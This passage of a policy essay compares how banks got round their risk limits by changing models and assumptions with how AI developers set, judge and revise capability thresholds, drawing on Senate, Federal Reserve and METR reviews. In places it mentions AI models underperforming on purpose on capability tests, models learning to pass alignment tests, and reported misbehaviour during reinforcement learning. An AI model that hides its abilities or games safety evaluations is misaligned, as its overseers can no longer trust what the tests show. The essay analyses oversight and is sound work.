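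*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar bias: when several banks shared in lending to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk. Regulators could make the same comparison for AI by asking several developers or outside evaluators to assess the same model. If the company that wanted to release the model consistently reported the lowest risk, regulators would have evidence of bias without waiting for a catastrophe.

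Pooling many cases reveals errors that a supervisor checking one model would probably miss. Suppose a bank predicts that nine of 500 borrowers (1.8%) will default, and 13 (2.6%) do. Even if the predicted rate were right, 13 or more defaults would occur about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. The same gap in hundreds of thousands of loan records would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

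The studies can therefore show that banks' risk numbers were systematically biased, and that the bias grew when banks gained more from it, but not why a particular bank's board acted as it did. The same low estimate might come from a trader's pressure on a risk manager, a sincere belief in a new model, or a board that never asked about the estimate. Only evidence from inside the bank, such as emails, minutes and interviews, can distinguish between these explanations.

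### How well a plain leverage ratio predicted failure

If banks' own risk estimates are biased, regulators might do better with a number that doesn't require any, such as the leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets), one of the simple rules that Haldane and Madouros defended.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a study led by the Bank of England, found that simple indicators often predicted the failure of individual banks in the 2008 crisis better than more complex ones. In a later journal version, Aikman et al. name the leverage ratio and the loan-to-deposit ratio as two that did well across large banks in several countries. In simulations, simple methods of calculating capital also did better than complex ones when data were scarce or extreme losses were relatively common.

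Aikman and colleagues then combined indicators in *fast-and-frugal trees*, short lists of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a bank's leverage ratio is below 4%. If it is, the tree flags the bank. Otherwise, the next question might be about the bank's funding, and so on. These trees predicted failures about as well as standard statistical methods that used more information, and they were easier to explain.

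These results come from one crisis, and few countries enforced a leverage ratio before it. A measure that predicted failure when banks had little reason to manipulate it might predict less well as a binding limit. The United States had a leverage requirement, but it gave little warning of how fragile American banks were before Lehman collapsed. An earlier study of American bank failures between 1989 and 1993 (Estrella and colleagues, 2000) found that the leverage ratio predicted failure only as well as the risk-weighted ratio up to two years ahead, and less well over longer periods.

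Capital ratios seem to be of little use for predicting a crisis in a whole country. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) studied 17 countries from 1870 to 2013 and found that the capital ratio had no value as a predictor of financial crises. A regulator could thus use a low leverage ratio to identify which banks are most likely to fail in a crisis, but not to predict when one will come.

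### Why regulators keep both ratios

The leverage ratio's main use may be to limit how much a bank gains by understating risk. Suppose regulators require capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of total assets. For a bank with $100 of assets,

required capital = the larger of 8% × average risk weight × $100 and 3% × $100

With an average risk weight of 50%, the bank needs $4 of capital. If it adjusts its models until the average weight is 30%, the risk-weighted rule requires only $2.40, but the leverage rule still requires $3. Once the average weight is below 37.5% (3 ÷ 8), more optimistic models don't reduce the capital the bank needs.

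The risk-weighted rule limits the opposite strategy of swapping safe assets for riskier ones, because the risk-weighted requirement starts to rise once the bank's average risk weight exceeds 37.5%. Under the two rules together, a bank can still gain from misreporting within a certain range, but it cannot reduce its capital without limit.

Regulators have added other limits since the German experience. Behn and colleagues describe an *input floor*, a minimum for the default probability a bank may use, and an *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total requirement compared with the standard method. The final Basel III rules set the input floor for corporate loans at 0.05%, far below the 0.53% of apparently very safe German loans that defaulted. The output floor gives more protection against default estimates that are too low, because it does not depend on the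 bank's own estimates.

Profits from trading during the day and from fees can hide a model's mistakes in backtesting. The Basel Committee therefore also has banks calculate a hypothetical result, which is what they would have gained or lost had their positions stayed the same since the previous evening. Banks count breaches for both the actual and hypothetical results, and the higher count determines the zone.

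Each trading desk must also pass a test of whether its model includes the factors that drive its profits. The bank compares the daily results the model calculates with the hypothetical ones. A desk loses the right to use its own model if the correlation between them is below 0.70, if their distributions differ too much, or if the desk has more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year. Unlike under the chip rule that Nvidia avoided, a desk cannot make up for failing one test by doing well on another.

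A second measure helps only if it captures something the first one misses. Neither capital ratio measures whether a bank could repay depositors who all want their money at once, so a bank can meet both requirements and still fail in a run. Two AI capability tests with similar written questions would have the same problem, since a model trained to do badly on one would probably do badly on the other.

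## What investigations found when two banks breached their own limits

Official investigators of two American banks got access to internal records from the months when each bank was over its own limits. Their findings show how each bank arrived at a low figure, which can't be learned from the statistics on under-reporting.

### JPMorgan's credit portfolio

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against companies defaulting. The buyer of protection, who is *short*, pays a regular premium to the seller, who is *long* and pays out if a default occurs. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations based its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), on nearly 90,000 documents and over 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. It found that the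 credit derivatives portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions. Javier Martin-Artajo, who managed the traders, instead sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut the assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing the risk models. The traders also bought long contracts to offset their short ones, which made the portfolio bigger.

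The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. Both limits applied to a one-day VaR at 95% confidence, which losses should exceed on 12 or 13 trading days a year. On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the bank over their limits, and they stayed over for four days.

Under the bank's written rules, a unit in breach had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit approved an exception. On 23 January, risk staff asked for a bank-wide limit of $140 million until the end of the month. They explained that a new model, due for approval within days, would cut the office's VaR by 44%. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, each replied "I approve." Dimon later told the investigators that such a decision normally took seconds. Drew raised the office's own limit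 to $105 million, and by 27 January the portfolio had exceeded that too.

### A new model in the middle of a breach

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders and reported to Martin-Artajo, had designed the new model. Hagan had never built a VaR model before, and had to type data into spreadsheets every trading day. The bank's model reviewers noticed the problem and asked for repairs, but set no deadline and approved the model on 30 January. Nobody completed them. The bank would normally have run a new model alongside the old one for several months, but it switched to this one at once, and the office's VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million.

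Under the old model, the office would have had to cut its VaR by 28% to get back to $95 million. Under the new model, it could raise its VaR by 44% before reaching the same limit. The bank had considered lowering the limit to $70 million when it changed the model, but never did. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once."

Under the new model, the office would have been within even a $70 million limit. If the bank had halved the limit to $47.5 million when the new model halved the measured risk, the office would still have been well over it. Whether the bank should have halved the limit depends on why it was set at $95 million. If that was the largest daily loss the bank would normally tolerate, and the new model was more accurate, the office really was within its limit. But if managers had chosen $95 million because it suited the old model's usual readings, halving the readings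 doubled the risk that the limit allowed. The bank had done only limited backtesting of the new model, so it had little basis for trusting it.

The VaR limit had restrained the traders until then. Bruno Iksil, who ran the portfolio, later wrote that the need to reduce VaR had kept it from being "long risk enough" in January. Once the new model was in place, the traders bought many more long contracts without breaching the office's limit. On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model. It would have been $192 million under the old one, more than the limit for the entire bank.

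The bank went back to the old model in May, after finding calculation errors in the new one. One error had probably halved the market volatility figure used in the calculation.

### More than 330 breaches in four months

The office used five kinds of limit, and the portfolio breached all of them.

| Measure | What it captures | First breach in 2012 | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spread, 0.01 points | Loss if the premiums on credit protection rise by 0.01 percentage points | 6 January | Nothing; staff planned to replace the measure |
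| VaR | Loss on an ordinary bad day | 16 January | Raised the limit, then changed the model |
| Credit spread, 10% | Loss if those premiums rise by a tenth | 22 March | Stopped trading but kept the positions |
| Stop-loss advisories | Actual losses over 1, 5 or 20 days | By 26 March | Nothing |
| Stress loss | Loss in an imagined crisis, such as an oil shock | 29 March | Nothing |

Altogether, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches between 1 January and 30 April.

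The longest breach was of the measure in the top row, which had a limit of $5 million. The reading was $18.7 million by 9 February and about $59 million, or 1,074% over the limit, by 17 April. When Drew heard about the breach in February, Drew replied, "I have no memory of this limit." Risk staff suggested raising the limit to between $20 million and $30 million. The two people who had to approve an increase never did, but the traders kept buying.

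The stop-loss advisories should have been the hardest to dispute, because they were based on actual losses rather than a model. But the bank's five-day total left out any day on which the portfolio had breached the one-day advisory. Suppose a portfolio with a one-day advisory of $70 million loses $80 million on Monday and $10 million on each of the next four days. It has lost $120 million in the week, but the bank would have reported $40 million. A member of the risk reporting staff said that including Monday would penalise the business twice. The traders had also been valuing their contracts at favourable prices, which made the daily losses look smaller. The bank later added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter.

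Only the breach of 22 March changed what the traders did. Drew considered that limit especially important and the next day ordered them to stop trading. Nobody ordered them to reduce the portfolio, which by then was so large that selling it would have moved prices sharply.

The bank's rules said that a breach required immediate action, but Dimon told investigators that it was meant to start a conversation. Peter Weiland, the office's senior risk officer, was best placed to insist on more, but he thought enforcing limits was the job of Drew, who also ran the business that took the risks. The office had no chief risk officer until January 2012, and its risk committee first met that year on 28 March, after the trading had stopped. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports of the breaches and advance notice of the new VaR model but asked no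 questions about either at the time.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

A further measure was meant to estimate, at 99% confidence, how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then interrupted the calculations for five weeks. The next estimate, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

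Weiland forwarded it to Martin-Artajo, commenting that the numbers "look like garbage." C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who led the bank's model development group, disagreed. In a 7 March email, he attributed the increase since January to $33 billion of additional long contracts and wrote that Weiland and other staff in Drew's office had confirmed the figure. Martin-Artajo disputed both the $33 billion and the method. Later that month the traders bought another $40 billion of long contracts.

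The portfolio lost $719 million in the first quarter, according to the bank's original figures. The total reached $2 billion in May, $4.4 billion by the end of June, and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

The losses came close to the $6.3 billion estimate partly by coincidence. The estimate was for a year of extreme stress, but the losses came in fairly calm markets and from a portfolio that had grown since February. One outcome can't establish that a 99% estimate was correct. The estimate's sharp rise was more informative than its level, because anyone at the bank could check the cause of the rise by looking at how much the traders had bought.

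Hagan also looked for a way to lower the result without changing the formula. The bank divided the portfolio into two books, only one of which was subject to this measure. Hagan proposed assigning each contract to whichever book produced the lowest total capital requirement. A colleague advised Hagan not to put such things in emails, but the bank let Hagan divide the existing contracts this way, provided only that each contract stayed in its book afterwards.

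### Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, and it put much of it into long-term bonds. Fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had breached its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk "on and off since 2017."

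The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the review, identifies the measure that was over its limit at the end of 2021 as *economic value of equity* at risk. Economic value of equity is the present value of everything a bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. The bank estimates how much it would fall if interest rates changed by a set amount, and the limit caps that estimated loss.

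The result depends on *duration*, which is roughly the percentage by which something loses value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. It is longer when the money is due further in the future. For a rise in rates,

fall in equity value ≈ rate rise × (bonds × bond duration − deposits × deposit duration)

The deposits reduce the loss because a bank gains from paying low interest on them when market rates are high. But customers can withdraw their money at any time, so the bank has to assume how long they will leave it there.

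Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds with a duration of 4, $90 of deposits with an assumed duration of 3, and therefore $10 of equity. If rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose $8 and the value of the deposits falls by $5.40. The bank's equity falls by $2.60, or 26%, which would breach a limit of 20%. If the bank now assumes a deposit duration of 3.5, the deposits offset $6.30 of the loss and equity falls by only 17%. The bank is then within its limit, although its bonds and customers have not changed. If all the customers withdrew their money at once, the duration of the deposits would be zero and the bank would lose $8 of its $10.

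In April 2022 SVB responded to the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits. The Federal Reserve calls the new assumptions "counterintuitive." Assuming a longer duration lowers the measured risk, but rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner. During the same period SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. By December, interest rates had risen from 0.25% to 4.5%.

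The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* finds that SVB's managers concentrated on profits and short-term measures of risk. One of these measures looked reassuring in the first half of 2022, when SVB expected rising rates to increase its *net interest income*, the interest it earns minus the interest it pays. A bank can earn more this year while its long-term bonds lose value, so measures of income and bond value can move in opposite directions and both be accurate. By October, SVB was forecasting a fall in net interest income too.

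### Failed liquidity tests and slow supervisors

In July 2022 SVB became subject to stricter federal rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals. From then on it repeatedly failed its own stress tests. Managers were slow to arrange more ways to borrow money and had not finished by March 2023. They also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that for both interest-rate risk and liquidity risk, SVB changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured" instead of fully dealing with them.

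On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. Together these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

SVB's liquidity shortfall violated a federal regulation, and the Federal Reserve concludes that its staff should have ordered the bank to fix it immediately. Instead, the bank and its supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational." Supervisors had also rated SVB's management of interest-rate risk as satisfactory despite years of breaches. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to improve its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

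The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) criticises the supervisors for not adapting their approach as the bank grew and for mishandling its transfer to the team for large banks. It also says they should have looked much more closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's bonds. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that they carried out no dedicated review of interest-rate risk despite warnings. By May 2023, the estimated cost to the federal deposit insurance fund was $16.1 billion.

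A single-number threshold also triggered the transfer, because the Federal Reserve assigns most banks with at least $100 billion of assets to its large-bank team. SVB crossed that threshold and moved in February 2021, which increased the number of supervisors from about eight to 20. But the new team needed time to learn about the bank, the rules gave SVB a long transition period, and a waiver delayed its first ratings under the large-bank system until August 2022. The threshold correctly identified a bank that needed more attention, but SVB had already bought the bonds by the time the stricter treatment took full effect.

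### Whether staff were right to doubt the numbers

The people who distrusted these measures had some good arguments. Hagan pointed out that the old VaR model predicted losses above its figure on at least five days in 100, yet the bank had not had one such day in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the probability of going 250 days without such a loss would have been about three in a million. The old model was almost certainly too cautious for that year's markets, as banks' VaR figures often are in calm periods.

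Weiland had a fair objection to the credit spread measure with the $5 million limit. The measure assumed that premiums on safe and risky companies would rise by the same 0.01 percentage points, although premiums on risky companies usually move more. Suppose a portfolio loses $5 million for each 0.01-point rise on safe companies and gains $1 million for each 0.01-point rise on risky ones. The measure gives a loss of $4 million. If risky companies' premiums rise five times as much as safe companies' premiums, the gains and losses cancel out.

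JPMorgan's investment bank, however, already used a better measure that adjusted for these differences, and the Chief Investment Office produced one in April, after newspapers had written about the trades. More detailed limits took effect on 1 May, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concludes that the portfolio would have breached those too if they had applied earlier.

The old VaR model's figures could be consistently too high and still show a real increase, as with SonarQube's repair estimates. In the three weeks before 10 January, the portfolio's VaR rose from $76 million to $93 million, which risk staff attributed mainly to new trades.

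The strongest argument against the office's existing limits is that none restricted the size of a position, which was what made the portfolio so dangerous. By April the office held $82 billion of contracts on a single credit index, equal to 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading. The investment bank had limits on positions of this kind. Dimon and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both later described the office's limits as inadequate. That is a reason to add a limit on position size, but the staff who criticised the existing measures were mostly asking for lower readings or higher limits.

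Some of SVB's numbers were misleading. The Federal Reserve writes that the risk measures chosen by the board gave "limited visibility" into the bank's weaknesses. A ratio that supervisors commonly used for smaller banks made SVB's funding look stable because it counted large business accounts as reliable deposits. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insured amount, which gave those customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve also finds that SVB "failed to identify its true liquidity risk and interest rate risk."

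People may also have learned to ignore the limit, because the bank had breached it on and off for five years without any obvious harm. Managers could reasonably have asked whether the limit was too strict, but they would have needed to answer that with evidence about how long customers would stay before changing the assumption.

### Who controls the model, the limit and the response

At both banks, at least some of the risk measures showed the danger in time to act on it. Better measures would have helped, but the banks could have worked around those too. A threshold does little to constrain people who can change how the bank calculates the number, get the limit raised on request, or carry on as before after a breach.

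JPMorgan's experience shows that blocking only one of these ways around a limit is not enough. Nobody raised the $5 million credit spread limit, but the traders could ignore it. The VaR limit did restrain them until an analyst on their side of the business supplied a new model. SVB's managers could change the assumption about deposits, so they didn't need a new limit or permission to exceed the old one. SonarQube users can similarly improve a technical debt ratio by raising the assumed time to write a line of code.

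JPMorgan responded to its losses by giving the office 260 limits. It also decided to report any breach that exceeded a limit by more than 30% or lasted at least three days to senior managers, including Jamie Dimon, the chief executive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that this would help, because the office had ignored five kinds of limit and Dimon had already known about the VaR breach. It preferred a rule requiring the bank to investigate each breach and reduce the position within a few days, without raising the limit.

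Such a rule also needs a way to correct bad models, since banning all changes would lock in errors. A bank could let its analysts propose a new model during a breach but keep applying the old one until the breach is over. People who don't report to the traders would then run both models on the same portfolio, explain the difference, and reset the limit if necessary. Keeping the old model might force a bank to sell some positions because of a faulty measure. That usually costs little compared with a loss of $6.2 billion, although a forced sale of a very large position can be expensive.

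AI developers often choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one, and some have rewritten their thresholds as their models improved. A developer could lower a model's hacking score by letting it use fewer tokens, just as SVB lowered its measured risk by changing an assumption. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could test the same model under the old and new settings and publish both scores. The old threshold would apply until somebody outside the release team approved the change.

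### The breaches that nobody investigates

Both investigations began because a bank had lost billions, so they can't show how often an ignored breach leads to a disaster. JPMorgan's deputy chief risk officer, Ashley Bacon, told the investigators that staff who breached a bank-wide limit sometimes "were told to get back under their limit." Those cases didn't lead to a scandal or a Senate report. Ignored breaches can also end well. The Chief Investment Office exceeded its stress limits eight times in the first half of 2011, sometimes for weeks, and later that year made about $400 million on a large credit bet.

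Hindsight may also make the warnings look clearer than they were. An email that dismisses a risk figure as garbage is damning after a $6.2 billion loss, but bank staff may send many similar emails about figures that really are wrong. Four former JPMorgan employees in London, including Iksil and Martin-Artajo, declined to be interviewed, so the Senate investigators had to infer their reasons from messages, recordings and the bank's interview notes. In SVB's case, the Federal Reserve was partly reviewing its own work, but it was not lenient.

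The two cases are therefore good evidence of how people can defeat a limit, but not of how often they do. To estimate how often, a regulator would need to randomly sample breaches, including those that caused no loss, and record whether the bank reduced the risk, raised the limit or changed the model.

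## What companies did when models approached a threshold

AI companies publish part of the reasoning behind their releases, so outsiders can study decisions that did not end in disaster. The main source is the *system card*, a report that a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports that cover its models together. The companies choose what goes into these documents, so the documents are a less complete record than the emails and recordings that investigators obtained from JPMorgan.

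### Anthropic's lower biology threshold

Anthropic's system cards call its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons CB-2. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific information that might help even experts. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same month, came to the same conclusion about those models.

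Reaching CB-1 affects how Anthropic releases a model more than whether Anthropic releases it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which won't perform certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic can also adjust those safeguards after a release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

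The 85% figure isn't enough to tell whether the change made the model more dangerous. Suppose the filters used to block 990 harmless requests and ten dangerous ones a day, and now block 150 in total. If the 150 include all ten dangerous requests, the change didn't reduce safety. If blocks fell by 85% for both kinds, eight or nine of the ten dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic could settle the question by running the old and new filters on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing how many each one missed.

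A company can also classify a model correctly and then fail to protect it properly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and as a result it raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low". No capability test would have found the gap, because the fault was in the safeguards that the threshold triggered.

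### Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, with some uncertainty. CB-2 depends on whether a model could stand in for the rare specialists that a new weapon requires. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for this decision, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on trials with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it could find dated from May 2026.

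In November 2026 it placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 too. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the trial's main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario involving either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

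Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on which of these numbers is used. A cut-off of ten working days saved would have put Mythos 5.2 above the threshold and Opus 5.5 below it, while a feasibility cut-off of 5 out of 10 would have put both below. Anthropic used its judgement instead. Mowshowitz describes the general procedure as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", but he thinks it usually leads to good decisions and agrees with this one. The objection is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed the decision.

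Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.2 even though the model stayed below CB-2. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that only vetted organisations have access, because the model is so capable in cybersecurity and biology. The public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards.

Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump before it happened, because each model does modestly better than the last until somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that held all of them back. Steady progress can produce a jump. If a weapon design requires ten correct judgements in a row, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time produces a sound design 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. A test that grades single judgements would show only gradual improvement.

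The jump might happen without a new model, because better tools could improve the results of one that Anthropic had already classified and released. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 trial had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability.

### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is easier to compare with a number, because a model can cross it by doubling the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In Anthropic's own example, doubling the speed means an 81-fold gain in a year. On the same basis, 1.9 times the speed would mean a 65-fold gain, and 3 times would mean a 729-fold gain.

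Even if METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold refer to the same quantity, an estimate of 1.9 can't show whether the company is above or below the threshold of 2 when the true value could be 3. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. A company that treats low risk as evidence that it has not crossed such a threshold loses the early warning.

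Anthropic's own evidence had also weakened. Its best task-based tests had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the company kept its "low" rating for automated research with noticeably less conviction. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, had already concluded that the company did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

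METR had much better access for its November work, but the public cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, though. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

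### METR's review of misalignment risk

Anthropic had no number to compare with a threshold in the August report's section on *misalignment*, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead argues from eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that the company has considered the right threats. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

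In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. This reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. For example, if a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims (a 10% chance), the ability to act on them (1%) and a failure of the safeguards (50%), the overall chance is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to act, the overall chance rises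 to 2.5%, even if the other two probabilities stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which limits how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. For example, if the company's method gave the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was high, that answer would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 20% to only about 16%.

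In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies across the industry don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or refute, and that a model that scores well on an alignment test may simply have learned in training how to do well on such tests. A numerical threshold for misalignment would therefore be premature, as xAI's limit on dishonesty was. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

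### Doubtful cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A policy written in words also needs a rule for cases in which the evidence is unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule it out. It released the model with extra monitoring and let security professionals apply for wider access.

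The classification soon led to a dispute about which safeguards it required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the model without certain safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Both sides accepted the High classification, so a more precise capability threshold would not have prevented the dispute.

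Google DeepMind uses *alert thresholds*, preset test results meant to warn the company before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Gemini 3 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert in November 2025. It solved nearly all the hard challenges in an older test but did not solve any challenge from start to finish in a newer, harder set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it.

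Both decisions rested on judgement, but the companies placed the burden of proof differently. OpenAI treated its model as dangerous because it could not show that the model wasn't. Google DeepMind looked more closely after its alert and counted the model's failures on the harder test in its favour. The second approach works only while the company keeps finding harder tests, because once a model solves the newest set, the company has no evidence to weigh against the alert.

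### What Anthropic took out of its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped cyber operations as a category of ability to watch. Under earlier versions, the company had promised to test models for this ability and to consider limiting access to those that had it, but had set no formal threshold.

Two months later, Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected organisations could use it, mainly to find and repair flaws in their own systems. This was one of the company's most cautious release decisions, but according to its system card, the policy had not required it. The policy no longer had a category for this danger and would not have prevented a general release.

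The cyber category was a small part of the revision. Version 3.0 also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the changes. Calvin complains that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises a compliance framework that Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, because it contains no binding rules about models used only inside the company.

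Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, including strict biology safeguards and the delay of Mythos. These steps are evidence of how the company behaves, but they don't address Calvin's point about commitments. A company that made a cautious choice in April may not make it again when a delay would cost more or a competitor is closer.

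### Telling learning from loosening

Companies have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Tests saturate, filters block harmless work, and a cautious first guess may turn out to be far too strict. But these revisions also make releases easier, so readers can't tell from a company's stated reason whether it was correcting a flawed threshold or just clearing the way for a release.

The timing of a change is some evidence of its motive. A company gains nothing immediately by changing a threshold that its models are far below, so a change just before a crossing deserves more suspicion, as with the new risk model JPMorgan introduced during a breach. But timing isn't conclusive, because people often notice a threshold's flaws only when a model gets close to it. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated research and new kinds of weapons among the policy changes between its February and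 August reports, when its models were approaching both thresholds. If it changed the research threshold to stay below it, the change did not clearly work, because METR still thought the July models might have crossed it.

A better check is to apply the old and new rules to every model the company has released. If the new rule leads to more sensible decisions for several past models, including stricter decisions for some, it probably reflects something the company has learned. If it changes only the decision on the model now awaiting release, the company probably wanted that decision. This check is hard when the rules are written in words, because people may disagree about how the old rule would have applied.

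The direction of repeated changes matters too. If a company's early thresholds were as likely to be too strict as too lax, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that six revisions in a row would all loosen them. However, a company that deliberately started out cautious would mostly loosen its thresholds as it learned. Outsiders would give it credit for this only if it had said at the start that it was being cautious.

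Some revisions replace one constraint with another. Version 3.0 dropped a promise to stop but introduced the risk reports, including the August report that METR criticised. Outsiders now know more about Anthropic's reasoning but have a weaker promise to hold it to. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether criticism changes what the company does. METR judged the February report inadequate, and by August Anthropic was less sure about automated research, but the saturated tests could explain that change just as well as METR's criticism could.

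### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

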